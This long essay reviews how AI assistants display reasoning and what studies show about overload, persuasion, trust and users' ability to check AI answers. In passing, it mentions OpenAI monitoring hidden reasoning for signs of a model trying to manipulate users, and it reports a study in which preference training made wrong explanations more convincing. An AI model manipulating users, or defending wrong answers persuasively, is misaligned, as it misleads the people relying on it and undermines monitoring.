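# How much AI reasoning to show users, and how to present it

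## What AI systems show users, and how understanding and trust are measured

An explanation here is anything an AI system displays about why it gave an answer or why a person should believe it, from a single percentage to many pages of text. In the 1970s, medical expert systems already let doctors ask which rules lay behind a diagnosis. Recent models produce much more text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a language model that the company trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek now also offer models that work this way.

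Someone has to decide how much of an AI system's reasoning to show the user. Showing more might help a non-expert notice a mistake, but it might also tire them or lead them to believe something false. Whether users feel overloaded, whether they understand, and whether they make better decisions are separate questions, but people often cite a study of one as if it answered another.

### One answer, five displays

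Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan, and the refusal letter cites a missed payment. She remembers paying that instalment four days late, and she has the bank statement. She asks an assistant whether she can challenge the refusal. It says she can, and that she should dispute the entry with the credit bureau, then ask the bank to reconsider once the bureau corrects it. The answer is the same in every row of this example, and only the material beside it changes.

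| Display | What she sees beside the answer |
| --- | --- |
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Confidence figure | "Confidence: 85%" |
| List of factors | "In favour: only four days late; bank statement proves payment. Against: other debts are high." |
| Reasoning summary | "I looked at the reason in the refusal letter, compared it with the payment date, and considered whether to approach the bank or the credit bureau first." |
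| Full reasoning trace | Several pages, beginning: "She mentions a credit bureau, so probably the United States. Four days late, though, and lenders normally report only after 30, so the entry looks wrong. Wait, does the letter give her other debts as a second reason? Then fixing the entry may not be enough..." |

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer, and a reasoning summary is a shortened account of it. Lists of factors come from older software, such as simple credit-scoring models, for which a program can calculate how much each input raised or lowered the score. A language model usually writes its list the same way it writes any other text, without such a calculation.

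Length is a poor guide to content here. The worry about her other debts matters a good deal to what she should do next. It appears in the short list and the trace but not in the summary, which is longer than the list. Another summary might have included it, but she can't know what a summary has left out. In the trace, the worry is mixed in with guesses about which country she lives in, and she may stop reading before she reaches it.

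If she now types "why?", the assistant will write a new justification, called a post-hoc explanation. It comes after the answer and is separate from the text that produced the answer, but on the screen it can look exactly like a reasoning summary. Designers can also combine forms in a layered display, which opens with a short explanation and gives more detail on request. These texts may differ in faithfulness, which is how far a text reflects what produced the answer. Anthropic considers a trace faithful if it truly describes the model's thinking.

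### What the main assistants display

As of late 2026, the big American developers do not disclose the full reasoning trace. OpenAI says in its current developer guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, that it does not expose the raw reasoning and that an app receives a summary only if its developer asks for one. The hidden text can run from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to tens of thousands, enough to fill dozens of printed pages.

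A reasoning summary can be readable and still be useless for deciding whether to believe the answer. In OpenAI's own sample, the model gives the capital of France in a six-word answer, accompanied by a summary of more than seventy words. Most of the summary concerns tone, such as whether to add a hint of Parisian charm and how to avoid fluff. Apart from calling the answer a well-known fact, it includes nothing that would help a doubtful reader check it.

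Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's guide to the same feature in its Claude models, describes a more restrictive approach. No setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and on newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the summary is off until a developer turns it on. A user who asks the model to include its reasoning in the answer may be refused. Anthropic also has a display for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. It shows notes, normally a sentence or two long, on what the model has just found and what it will do next, while the reasoning stays hidden. The model writes these notes for the person watching, so they are closer to status updates than to a record of its reasoning.

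Google also returns only summaries of its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models' reasoning, and only on request. It recommends reading them when an answer is wrong, to see how the model broke down the task.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and whoever runs one can see its full reasoning. *Thinking Mode*, which documents the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 models, describes a service that returns the full trace with the answer and has reasoning on by default. A full trace can be short. DeepSeek's sample trace for a question about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou starts with two sentences about what the user wants and the need to get the date before looking up the forecast. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also produce raw reasoning that developers can read, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises people who build apps on them not to show it to end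 users, since it may contain harmful material or private instructions from the developer.

These rules all cover what a developer can obtain. The developer still decides what users see, and can hide a DeepSeek trace completely. An app that runs on Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra can show at most a summary.

### The reasons the companies give

OpenAI gave three reasons in 2024 for hiding o1's reasoning traces: user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. It explained only the monitoring. The company wants to be able to read the raw trace for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI cannot train the trace to follow its policies or to please readers. As a result, the trace may contain things the company does not want users to see. OpenAI admitted that hiding the trace has disadvantages, and said it tries to make up for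 them by teaching the model to include useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

The competitive reason for hiding reasoning traces is probably to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's output. Long traces are good material for this. OpenAI now describes some of its restrictions on reusing reasoning between requests as safeguards against distillation. DeepSeek's earlier documentation, by contrast, invited users to view, display and distill the traces.

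When Anthropic introduced this kind of reasoning in Claude, it chose to make the raw text visible. The first benefit it listed was trust, because people who can watch the model think can more easily understand and check its answers. According to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full text, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. The reason Anthropic now gives for summarising is "preventing misuse". That may well be a good reason, but it does not address the earlier argument that seeing the reasoning helps people check answers.

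Google's case for summaries comes closest to the interests of ordinary users. In its May 2025 blog post *Gemini 2.5*, Google presented summaries with headings and key details, which it hoped would make the model easier to understand and debug. The raw reasoning text disappeared at the same time from AI Studio, Google's web tool for trying out its models, and many developers complained in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that very few users of the Gemini app read the thoughts or ever will, so summaries make a better product there. He accepted that developers had good uses for the raw text, and could imagine it becoming a critical requirement as models do more of their work inside the reasoning steps.

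Kilpatrick gave no figure for "very few", though the claim is plausible. The claim is about users' habits, so it doesn't establish how reading a trace affects the people who do read one, or whether the summary helps everyone else more than showing nothing would. Answering those questions takes experiments, and their results depend heavily on what the experimenters measure.

### Five things a study can measure

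The easiest thing to ask users is whether they felt overloaded. Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory, and researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that NASA developed in the 1980s. After the task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and researchers combine the six ratings into one score. The score measures how hard the task felt, so the loan applicant may report a very low load if she scrolls past eight pages of reasoning without reading a line.

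To test comprehension, researchers need to ask users questions that have right answers. For example, they could ask users of an assistant that reviews credit files what it treated as a problem in a file, and what it would have advised if a payment had been forty days late. The second question is harder because users have to predict the AI's behaviour in a case they haven't seen. Many studies instead ask people how well they feel they understood, which measures a feeling rather than comprehension. Even users who can follow every step of an argument may not know that one of its premises is false.

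Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, for example by rating it from 1 to 7 on a questionnaire. Reliance is whether they follow the AI's answer in their own decision. The two can differ, since someone may call an assistant untrustworthy but still use the letter it wrote to the credit bureau because writing one themselves takes more work.

The crudest measure of reliance is how often the person's final decision agrees with the AI. This counts people who would have reached the same view alone. A better design has them answer first, then shows them the AI's answer and lets them revise, so that the researcher can count how often they switch. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

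weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If the applicant first estimates her chance of success at 30%, the assistant estimates it at 70% and she settles on 60%, the weight is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, because she moved three quarters of the way to the assistant's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

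High reliance is good when the AI is right and bad when it is wrong, so none of these numbers can show by itself whether an explanation helped. A study has to measure decision quality to find that out, usually as the share of final decisions that are correct. The experimenter must already know the correct answers, which are rarely available in real loan disputes, so many studies use quiz questions or old cases with known outcomes.

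### Two readers and a hundred answers

Even decision quality can be misleading if a study reports it as one number. In a hypothetical study, two readers each accept or reject the same 100 AI answers, 80 of which are right. Reader A sees only the answers, while Reader B also sees an explanation for each one.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts a right answer (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
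| Rejects a right answer (of 80) | 20 | 4 |
| Accepts a wrong answer (of 20) | 12 | 18 |
| Rejects a wrong answer (of 20) | 8 | 2 |
| Judges correctly (of 100) | 68 | 78 |

B has higher overall accuracy than A, 78 to 68, but catches only 2 errors where A catches 8. Following the AI when it is wrong is overreliance, and B does it 90% of the time, compared with 60% for A. Reporting only overall accuracy would hide this and suggest that the explanation works.

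B's gain comes from accepting more answers, 94 against A's 72. Someone who accepted all 100 without reading anything would score 80, higher than either of them. Trust is calibrated when it matches reliability, so that a person accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. By that standard, the explanation did not help B. A is 15 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one (75% against 60%), while B is only 5 points more likely (95% against 90%). Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the general readiness to say yes. Its measure of that ability, d′, is about 0.42 for A and 0.36 for B, so nearly all of the change is in the readiness to say yes.

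Which reader is better off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If rejecting a right answer does one unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does *k* units, A's mistakes do 20 + 12*k* units of harm and B's do 4 + 18*k*. B does better when *k* is below about 2.7, and A does better when it is above that. B's habits are fine for trivia, but A's are probably safer for someone who could miss a legal deadline because of bad advice. The comparison also depends on the share of wrong answers in the test.

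Error recovery is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person both rejects and replaces with the right one. If A rejects 8 of the AI's 20 wrong answers but finds the right answer in only 5 of those cases, A's error recovery is 5 out of 20, or 25%. With yes-or-no questions, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, so the two counts are the same. A study that uses such questions cannot show whether people could have found the right answer themselves.

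Confidence figures require separate measures. They are well calibrated if answers given a particular percentage are right that percentage of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

An assistant that showed "80%" beside each of the 100 answers would have perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.16, but it would not help a reader find the 20 errors. If it instead showed 90% beside 80 of the answers, of which 72 were right, and 40% beside the other 20, of which 8 were right, calibration would still be perfect and the Brier score would fall to 0.12. A reader who accepted the first group and rejected the second, without reading any reasoning, would judge 84 answers correctly and catch 12 of the 20 errors.

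## Why more detail might help, overload or persuade

A confidence figure takes a second to read, while a full reasoning trace can take half an hour. Researchers disagree about what readers gain from the extra time. Some expect a longer explanation to overload people, so that they skip parts and make worse decisions. Others expect it to persuade people, whether or not the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the reader check the answer. Much of the theory is older than language models and comes from research on teaching, management and persuasion, so applying it to reasoning traces involves some guesswork.

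### More than a reader can hold in mind

Working memory holds the few things a person is thinking about at one moment, and unfamiliar material fills it quickly. In the late 1980s the educational psychologist John Sweller built cognitive load theory on this limit. Intrinsic load comes from the material and depends on how many parts a learner must keep in mind at once to understand it. Extraneous load comes from the presentation. If a textbook page refers to Part B without saying where it is, students put effort into searching instead of learning. The two loads add up, so clumsy presentation does little harm when the material is easy but a lot when it is hard.

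The loan applicant has to keep in mind the late payment, the 30-day reporting rule, the order in which to write to the bureau and the bank, and her other debts. The trace's guesses about her country add extraneous load. A credit lawyer would cope better with the same text, because knowledge already stored in long-term memory takes up little room in working memory. However, Sweller's theory is about students, who have to get through the chapter, whereas the applicant can skip text when it overloads her.

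Management researchers have a similar idea called information overload, which Eppler and Mengis (2003) traced through 97 articles in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*. The usual claim is that more information improves decisions up to a point and then quickly makes them worse. This inverted-U curve goes back to work by Schroder, Driver and Streufert in 1967. Eppler and Mengis acknowledge that other researchers disputed the curve, but call it "finally confirmed". Hwang and Lin (1999) were less sure in *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*. They pooled 31 experiments because results in the field were inconsistent, and suggested that load may depend on the kind of information as well as the amount.

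The inverted U is also hard to test because it does not predict where the peak will be. A study that compares a short explanation with a long one can find that length helps, hurts or makes no difference, and any of these results would fit the curve. An experimenter needs at least three lengths to see a rise followed by a fall.

### Why people leave most causes out

When people explain things to each other, they avoid overload by leaving nearly everything out. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. He cites a story about a fatal car accident that contains over 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs, but people mention only a few of them. They tend to pick whatever was unusual. For example, faulty seals seem a better explanation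 of the 1986 Challenger explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every launch.

People also want contrastive explanations, which give the reason one thing happened instead of another. In an example from *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), an AI has to tell a similar bird from a magpie. Both birds have a beak, feathers, wings and feet, so a good explanation would mention the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan. Similarly, the loan applicant may only want to know why she should write to the credit bureau before the bank. The AI could tell her in one sentence that the bank will probably rely on the bureau's record until someone corrects it.

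The difficulty is guessing which alternative the reader has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) recommends using the answer the person would probably have given without help. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubted the underlying theory that all causal explanations are contrastive, and thought older theories could deal with the ones that are.

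Miller's findings are mostly about which explanations people ask for and like, and people can like a bad explanation. He describes an experiment in which Tania Lombrozo gave participants a patient whose symptoms could be caused by one disease or by several together. They preferred the single disease even when the combination was statistically more likely. Detail can also mislead people. In another study, participants rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" a more likely reason for Fred's trip to a restaurant than "Fred was hungry". The longer explanation can't be more likely, because Fred is hungry in every case where he is both hungry and carrying money.

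### Length as a sign of quality

In the 1980s, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed one influential theory of persuasion, and Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly developed another. In both, people weigh a message's arguments if they are willing and able to think about it, and otherwise rely on cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Chaiken suggested that length is one of these cues. People may learn to treat length as a sign of strength if the strong cases they have seen were usually longer. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) challenged the division between weighing arguments and relying on cues, and proposed a single process in which people treat both as evidence.

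Petty and Cacioppo found in 1984 that people who seemed to be relying on cues agreed more with nine arguments than with three. But nine arguments contain more information than three, so agreeing more may have been reasonable. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) kept the content roughly constant in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*. They asked 120 students to list what they knew about protecting the environment and what they had done to protect it. A week or two later, each student read an interview in which a graduate student argued against protecting it. Every version of the interview had three arguments, either strong or weak. Each argument was about 160 words in the long versions and about half that in the short ones, with essentially the same information.

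Students who had listed little knowledge were more persuaded by the long versions, while length made no reliable difference to the others. The largest shift was among students with little knowledge who read the long version of the weak arguments. They averaged 5.86 on a 15-point scale where higher scores meant less support for protection, compared with 4.21 for those who read the short version. The average before the experiment was 2.18. This evidence is suggestive, not strong, because each combination had only 8 to 14 students and the overall test of whether length mattered more to less knowledgeable students was not significant.

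Critics have found a circularity elsewhere in this research. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’ Arguments* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo define a strong message as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts in people who think about it, so it is unsurprising that strong messages persuade careful readers. The objection does not affect the findings on length, because length is measured by counting words.

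Besides length, readers are also influenced by processing fluency, the ease with which they take in a text, because they tend to mistake ease for truth. Reasoning traces are long but often rough, which makes their effect harder to predict. A trace full of second thoughts might impress readers with its length but put them off with its style, while a polished summary a tenth as long could be more persuasive.

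Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found signs of such an effect in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, which used AI models as readers. When these readers saw only the answers to school arithmetic problems, they missed some wrong ones. They caught 72% of these when they also saw explanations from an early version of a small language model, and 60% when the explanations came from a version further trained on which responses people prefer. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made wrong answers sound more convincing, though they did not measure fluency separately.

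### Feeling that one understands

A reader may also accept an answer because its explanation gives them a false sense of understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they asked people to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then write step-by-step explanations of four of them. People's ratings dropped after they tried to explain. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that this may be partly because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work.

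Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered the gaps in their understanding by writing explanations. People who only read an AI's explanation may not notice such gaps. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* warns that people seem particularly likely to overestimate their understanding when someone else explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will grow as AI makes answers easier to get.

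In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Explanations do not always make people more confident or more reliant on the AI. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two different kinds of explanation. People's ratings of how much they relied on the AI did not differ either, though such ratings can miss changes in behaviour. By contrast, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often.

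### Checking an answer without solving the problem

Suppose an AI claims that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the claim or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the path, they can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a route. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a related account in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

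Even with a maze, checking the AI's path can confirm that there is a way out but can't rule one out. If the path crosses a wall, another path may still work. The explanation also has to fit the question. If there are three exits and the AI names the nearest, a path to that exit does not help much, because the reader would still have to measure the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to all three would help. More detail is better here because the reader needs it to compare the exits.

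Suppose a hospital's AI predicts a 30% chance that a patient will be readmitted within a year, and lists age, kidney function and earlier admissions as the reasons. A doctor can check each reason against the patient's file but can't confirm that together they amount to 30%, and the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. A longer explanation would not change that. An explanation can still expose a blunder, as when an AI bases a lung cancer diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. But the doctor then has to make the diagnosis from scratch, and the AI's answer may still be right. When nobody can check an answer, Fok and Weld recommend following the person or the AI, whichever is more likely to be right. A track record is more useful for judging that than a long argument.

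The loan applicant can check only part of the assistant's explanation. She can compare the payment date with her bank statement, and she can check the 30-day rule if the assistant links to it. She can't check in advance the assistant's forecast about whether the bank will reconsider.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than whether the reader can check the answer. Someone can check the path an AI draws through a maze without knowing whether the AI found it that way. A post-hoc explanation can therefore be useful, while a perfectly faithful trace can be useless if it doesn't help the reader check the answer.

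Spotting an error is only half of error recovery. If a reader can always tell whether the AI is right, and otherwise solves the problem alone, then

final accuracy = AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × reader's own accuracy

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right only 10% of the time. With its help, someone who would score 80% alone reaches 82%, and someone who would score 50% alone reaches 55%. If the AI were right 80% of the time, they would reach 96% and 90%. Their error recovery (the share of the AI's errors they correct) is 80% and 50% in both cases, assuming the questions the AI gets wrong are no harder for them than the rest.

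Fok and Weld also listed 29 published results and noted whether a person with an AI did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases where the explanation let the person check the AI's answer. Of the other 24, the pair did better in only three, and in those three it also did better when the person saw just the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known.

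A newer experiment, reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), supports them more directly. Participants judged whether facts that an AI had supposedly taken from science articles were correct, and about 30% were wrong. Some participants saw the whole article, others its three most relevant paragraphs, and others a language model's explanation. People who saw the paragraphs were faster than those who saw the article, and about as accurate. People who saw the explanations were also fast, but they accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so the result applies best to systems that defend their answers whether or not they are right.

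Explanations may add little for people who can already check an answer themselves. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, 19 mathematically able students judged answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one, a difference of about four judgements out of 152.

### How to tell the accounts apart

More than one account can be true of the same reader. In Petty and Cacioppo's theory, someone who wants to follow an argument but can't will fall back on cues, so an overloaded reader may be more easily persuaded by an explanation's length. To separate the accounts, a study needs to record agreement with right and wrong answers separately, along with workload and confidence. The table shows what each account predicts as an explanation gets longer. Fok and Weld make claims only about decisions, so the workload and confidence entries for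 verification are extrapolations.

| Account | Workload | Agreement with the AI | Error recovery | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overload | Rises until people start skipping text | Becomes more erratic | Falls beyond some length | Falls as people get confused |
| Persuasion | Changes little if people judge by appearance | Rises for right and wrong answers | Falls | Rises, even when the AI is wrong |
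| Verification, when the added text makes checking easier | Stays below that of solving the problem alone | Rises for right answers and falls for wrong ones | Rises for people able to find the right answer | Rises for right answers and falls for wrong ones |
| Verification, when it does not | Rises for people who read it | Tracks the AI's correctness no better | Does not improve | Tracks the AI's correctness no better |

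## Experiments with simple prediction models

Before AI systems could write pages of reasoning, researchers tested explanations of simpler software, such as a list of rules or a formula for house prices. An experimenter can add one rule to a list without changing anything else, whereas a longer reasoning trace usually differs from a shorter one in content as well as length.

### Longer rules and new terms

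In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online to judge recommendations for imaginary aliens. Each participant saw a few facts about an alien, a list of rules about what it liked to eat, and a recommended meal, and had to say whether the meal followed from the rules. In a medical version, the facts were symptoms and the recommendations were drugs. The aliens were used so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

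The lists had 2, 6 or 10 lines. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly about meals, and 3.3 seconds for drugs, so a ten-line list took roughly half a minute longer than a two-line one. Satisfaction fell by just under 0.2 points per line on a ten-point scale.

New terms slowed people even more. Some lists defined a term, such as "windy" for when the alien is coughing or checking the news, and then used it in a later rule. Each extra term added 8.4 seconds for meals and 4.6 for drugs. People were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rule spelled out the whole condition instead of using a named term, the opposite of what Narayanan and colleagues had expected.

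Accuracy changed much less. In the medical version it fell slightly as lists got longer and rose slightly as they gained new terms, perhaps because the terms made people concentrate. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a follow-up with 900 people and two more tasks. One was to work out the recommendation from the rules, and the other was to say whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference. New terms added up to about 20 seconds and longer lists about 10, but neither had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The what-if questions were harder than working out a recommendation, however long the explanation was.

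These results don't show that complicated explanations are harmless. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty was likely to appear as extra time, whereas someone using an assistant at home can stop reading. Lage and colleagues also dropped people who failed the practice questions, and analysed only 367 of the 900. Many of the others were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have been unable to follow the rules, and those are the most important people to include in a study of overload.

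The alien tasks also measure comprehension rather than decision quality, because a meal can follow from the rules even if the rules are wrong about the alien.

### A formula for apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes. In its four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions for the main test apartments. Some also saw the formula behind the predictions, and others did not. The formula used either two facts about the apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight.

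In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, the last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how many bedrooms there were, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The result was the same in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants and cut prices to a tenth to match typical American homes.

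The shorter formula helped people understand the model. Those who saw it were the best at guessing what the model would predict for a new apartment. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box did, even though copying the model would have given them better estimates. This was true in the first experiment even though they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

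In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. Seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout, and that estimating first had made them look at it properly. They tested this on another 800 people by adding a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who didn't see it. Both groups made better estimates when they were warned, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

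Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the problem to information overload. That term may be too strong, because they didn't measure workload and the formula in the last experiment used only two facts. Distraction seems at least as good a description. The warning also identified the problem directly, so it would have helped people who had missed it for any reason.

The first two experiments provide better evidence of overload, because people who saw the eight-fact formula made the worst estimates for ordinary apartments. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after they had the results.

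### What people lose when an explanation leaves things out

Short explanations have drawbacks too. In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2013) varied the explanations a music recommender gave users. They distinguished soundness (telling nothing but the truth) from completeness (telling the whole truth). If a recommender uses both the artist and the tempo of a song, an explanation that mentions only the artist can be sound but not complete. According to Lage and colleagues' summary of the study, completeness was important for building an accurate picture of how the system worked.

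The study was qualitative, so it can't show how much completeness is enough. It also concerned a product that people use repeatedly. A listener can benefit every day from learning how a recommender works, while the loan applicant may need her assistant's advice about the credit bureau only once.

In *How Much Information?*, René Kizilcec (2016) studied trust instead of understanding. Students in an online course graded each other's work, and an algorithm turned these marks into final grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less. Some explanation of how the grading worked restored their trust, but more detail removed it again.

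This is the inverted-U curve that overload researchers predict, but it describes only stated trust. The students who saw the most detail may have been confused, or they may have found good reasons to doubt their grades. Kizilcec's result shows that designers can't assume more transparency will increase trust, but not which students were right about the grading.

### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

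In many early studies, people made more accurate decisions with an AI that explained its answers than they did alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI will raise their score, even if it also makes them stop thinking.

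Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence figure, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer. For logic questions, it was an argument of at most two sentences that one of the researchers wrote or adapted from a test-preparation book.

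On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The overall figures combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The persuasion account predicts this pattern, which also resembles the behavior of Reader B in the earlier example, who accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

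The exception was book reviews, where explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI's mistakes on these reviews were mostly easy to spot, and participants found out after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues think participants may have noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. Most users of AI assistants don't get feedback this quickly.

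People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw highlights chosen by a person called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence figure, but the first group did not make significantly better decisions.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) also found no significant gain from explanations, but it found no rise in agreement. Its 300 participants saw short profiles of real people. Half predicted whether each person had a high income, and the other half predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The AI's predictions were correct about 84% of the time for income and 69% for reoffending. A third of the participants had no AI, a third saw its prediction, and a third saw the prediction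 and a simple if-then rule behind it.

On the income task, both groups with the AI did better than the group without it, but people who also saw the rule did not do significantly better than those who saw only the prediction. The rule did not change how often people followed right or wrong predictions. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the group that saw only the prediction, it would have been reasonable but wrong to conclude that explanations improve decisions. Only 14 of the 200 people with an AI were more accurate than it was, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation.

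The two experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why only one of them found more agreement. An if-then rule about a stranger's income may be less persuasive than a short argument. Alufaisan and colleagues also had only 50 people in each group, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who follow a wrong answer when the explanation could have shown them the mistake are often saving effort. A person can accept the AI's answer, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting is easiest, but it leads to a mistake whenever the AI is wrong. People weigh the effort of the other two options against the benefit of being right, though not necessarily consciously.

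A simplified version of the choice between accepting and checking is that checking is worthwhile when

chance that the AI is wrong × value of a right answer > effort of checking

If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and a check always leads to the right answer, checking is worth up to 10 cents when a right answer earns 50 cents. When a right answer earns 1 cent, checking is worth up to a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother.

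On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this is why the explanations in Bansal's study failed. Reviews are so easy to judge that an explanation saves hardly any work, and an argument about a logic question can be as hard to assess as the question itself.

They tested the account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits was reachable from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also showed its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The five experiments involved 731 people, and the researchers used some of their data more than once.

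| What varied | People | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze size (10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 squares), with or without a highlighted path | 340 | Highlighting reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right...") | 340, half of them from the first experiment | Overreliance was higher with written directions, in medium and large mazes |
| How clearly the path showed a mistake | 286, only 31 of them new | Overreliance fell to zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
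| Payment of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | 114 | Overreliance was lower at 50 cents |
| How much pay people would give up to get an explanation | 76 | Out of 100 credits, people gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions |

The written directions give the same route as the highlighted path, but in a further analysis they were no better than showing no explanation. People had to trace each step on the maze themselves to use them. Most reasoning traces are more like the written directions, because readers have to check each statement against a document or set of facts elsewhere. The loan applicant would find it easier to check the payment date if the assistant showed it next to the matching line of her bank statement.

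Only 15 people saw the blue path in the third experiment, so the zero is limited evidence. A real system could also rarely offer such a path, because software that could detect that its path had crossed a wall could also detect that its answer might be wrong, and look for another exit.

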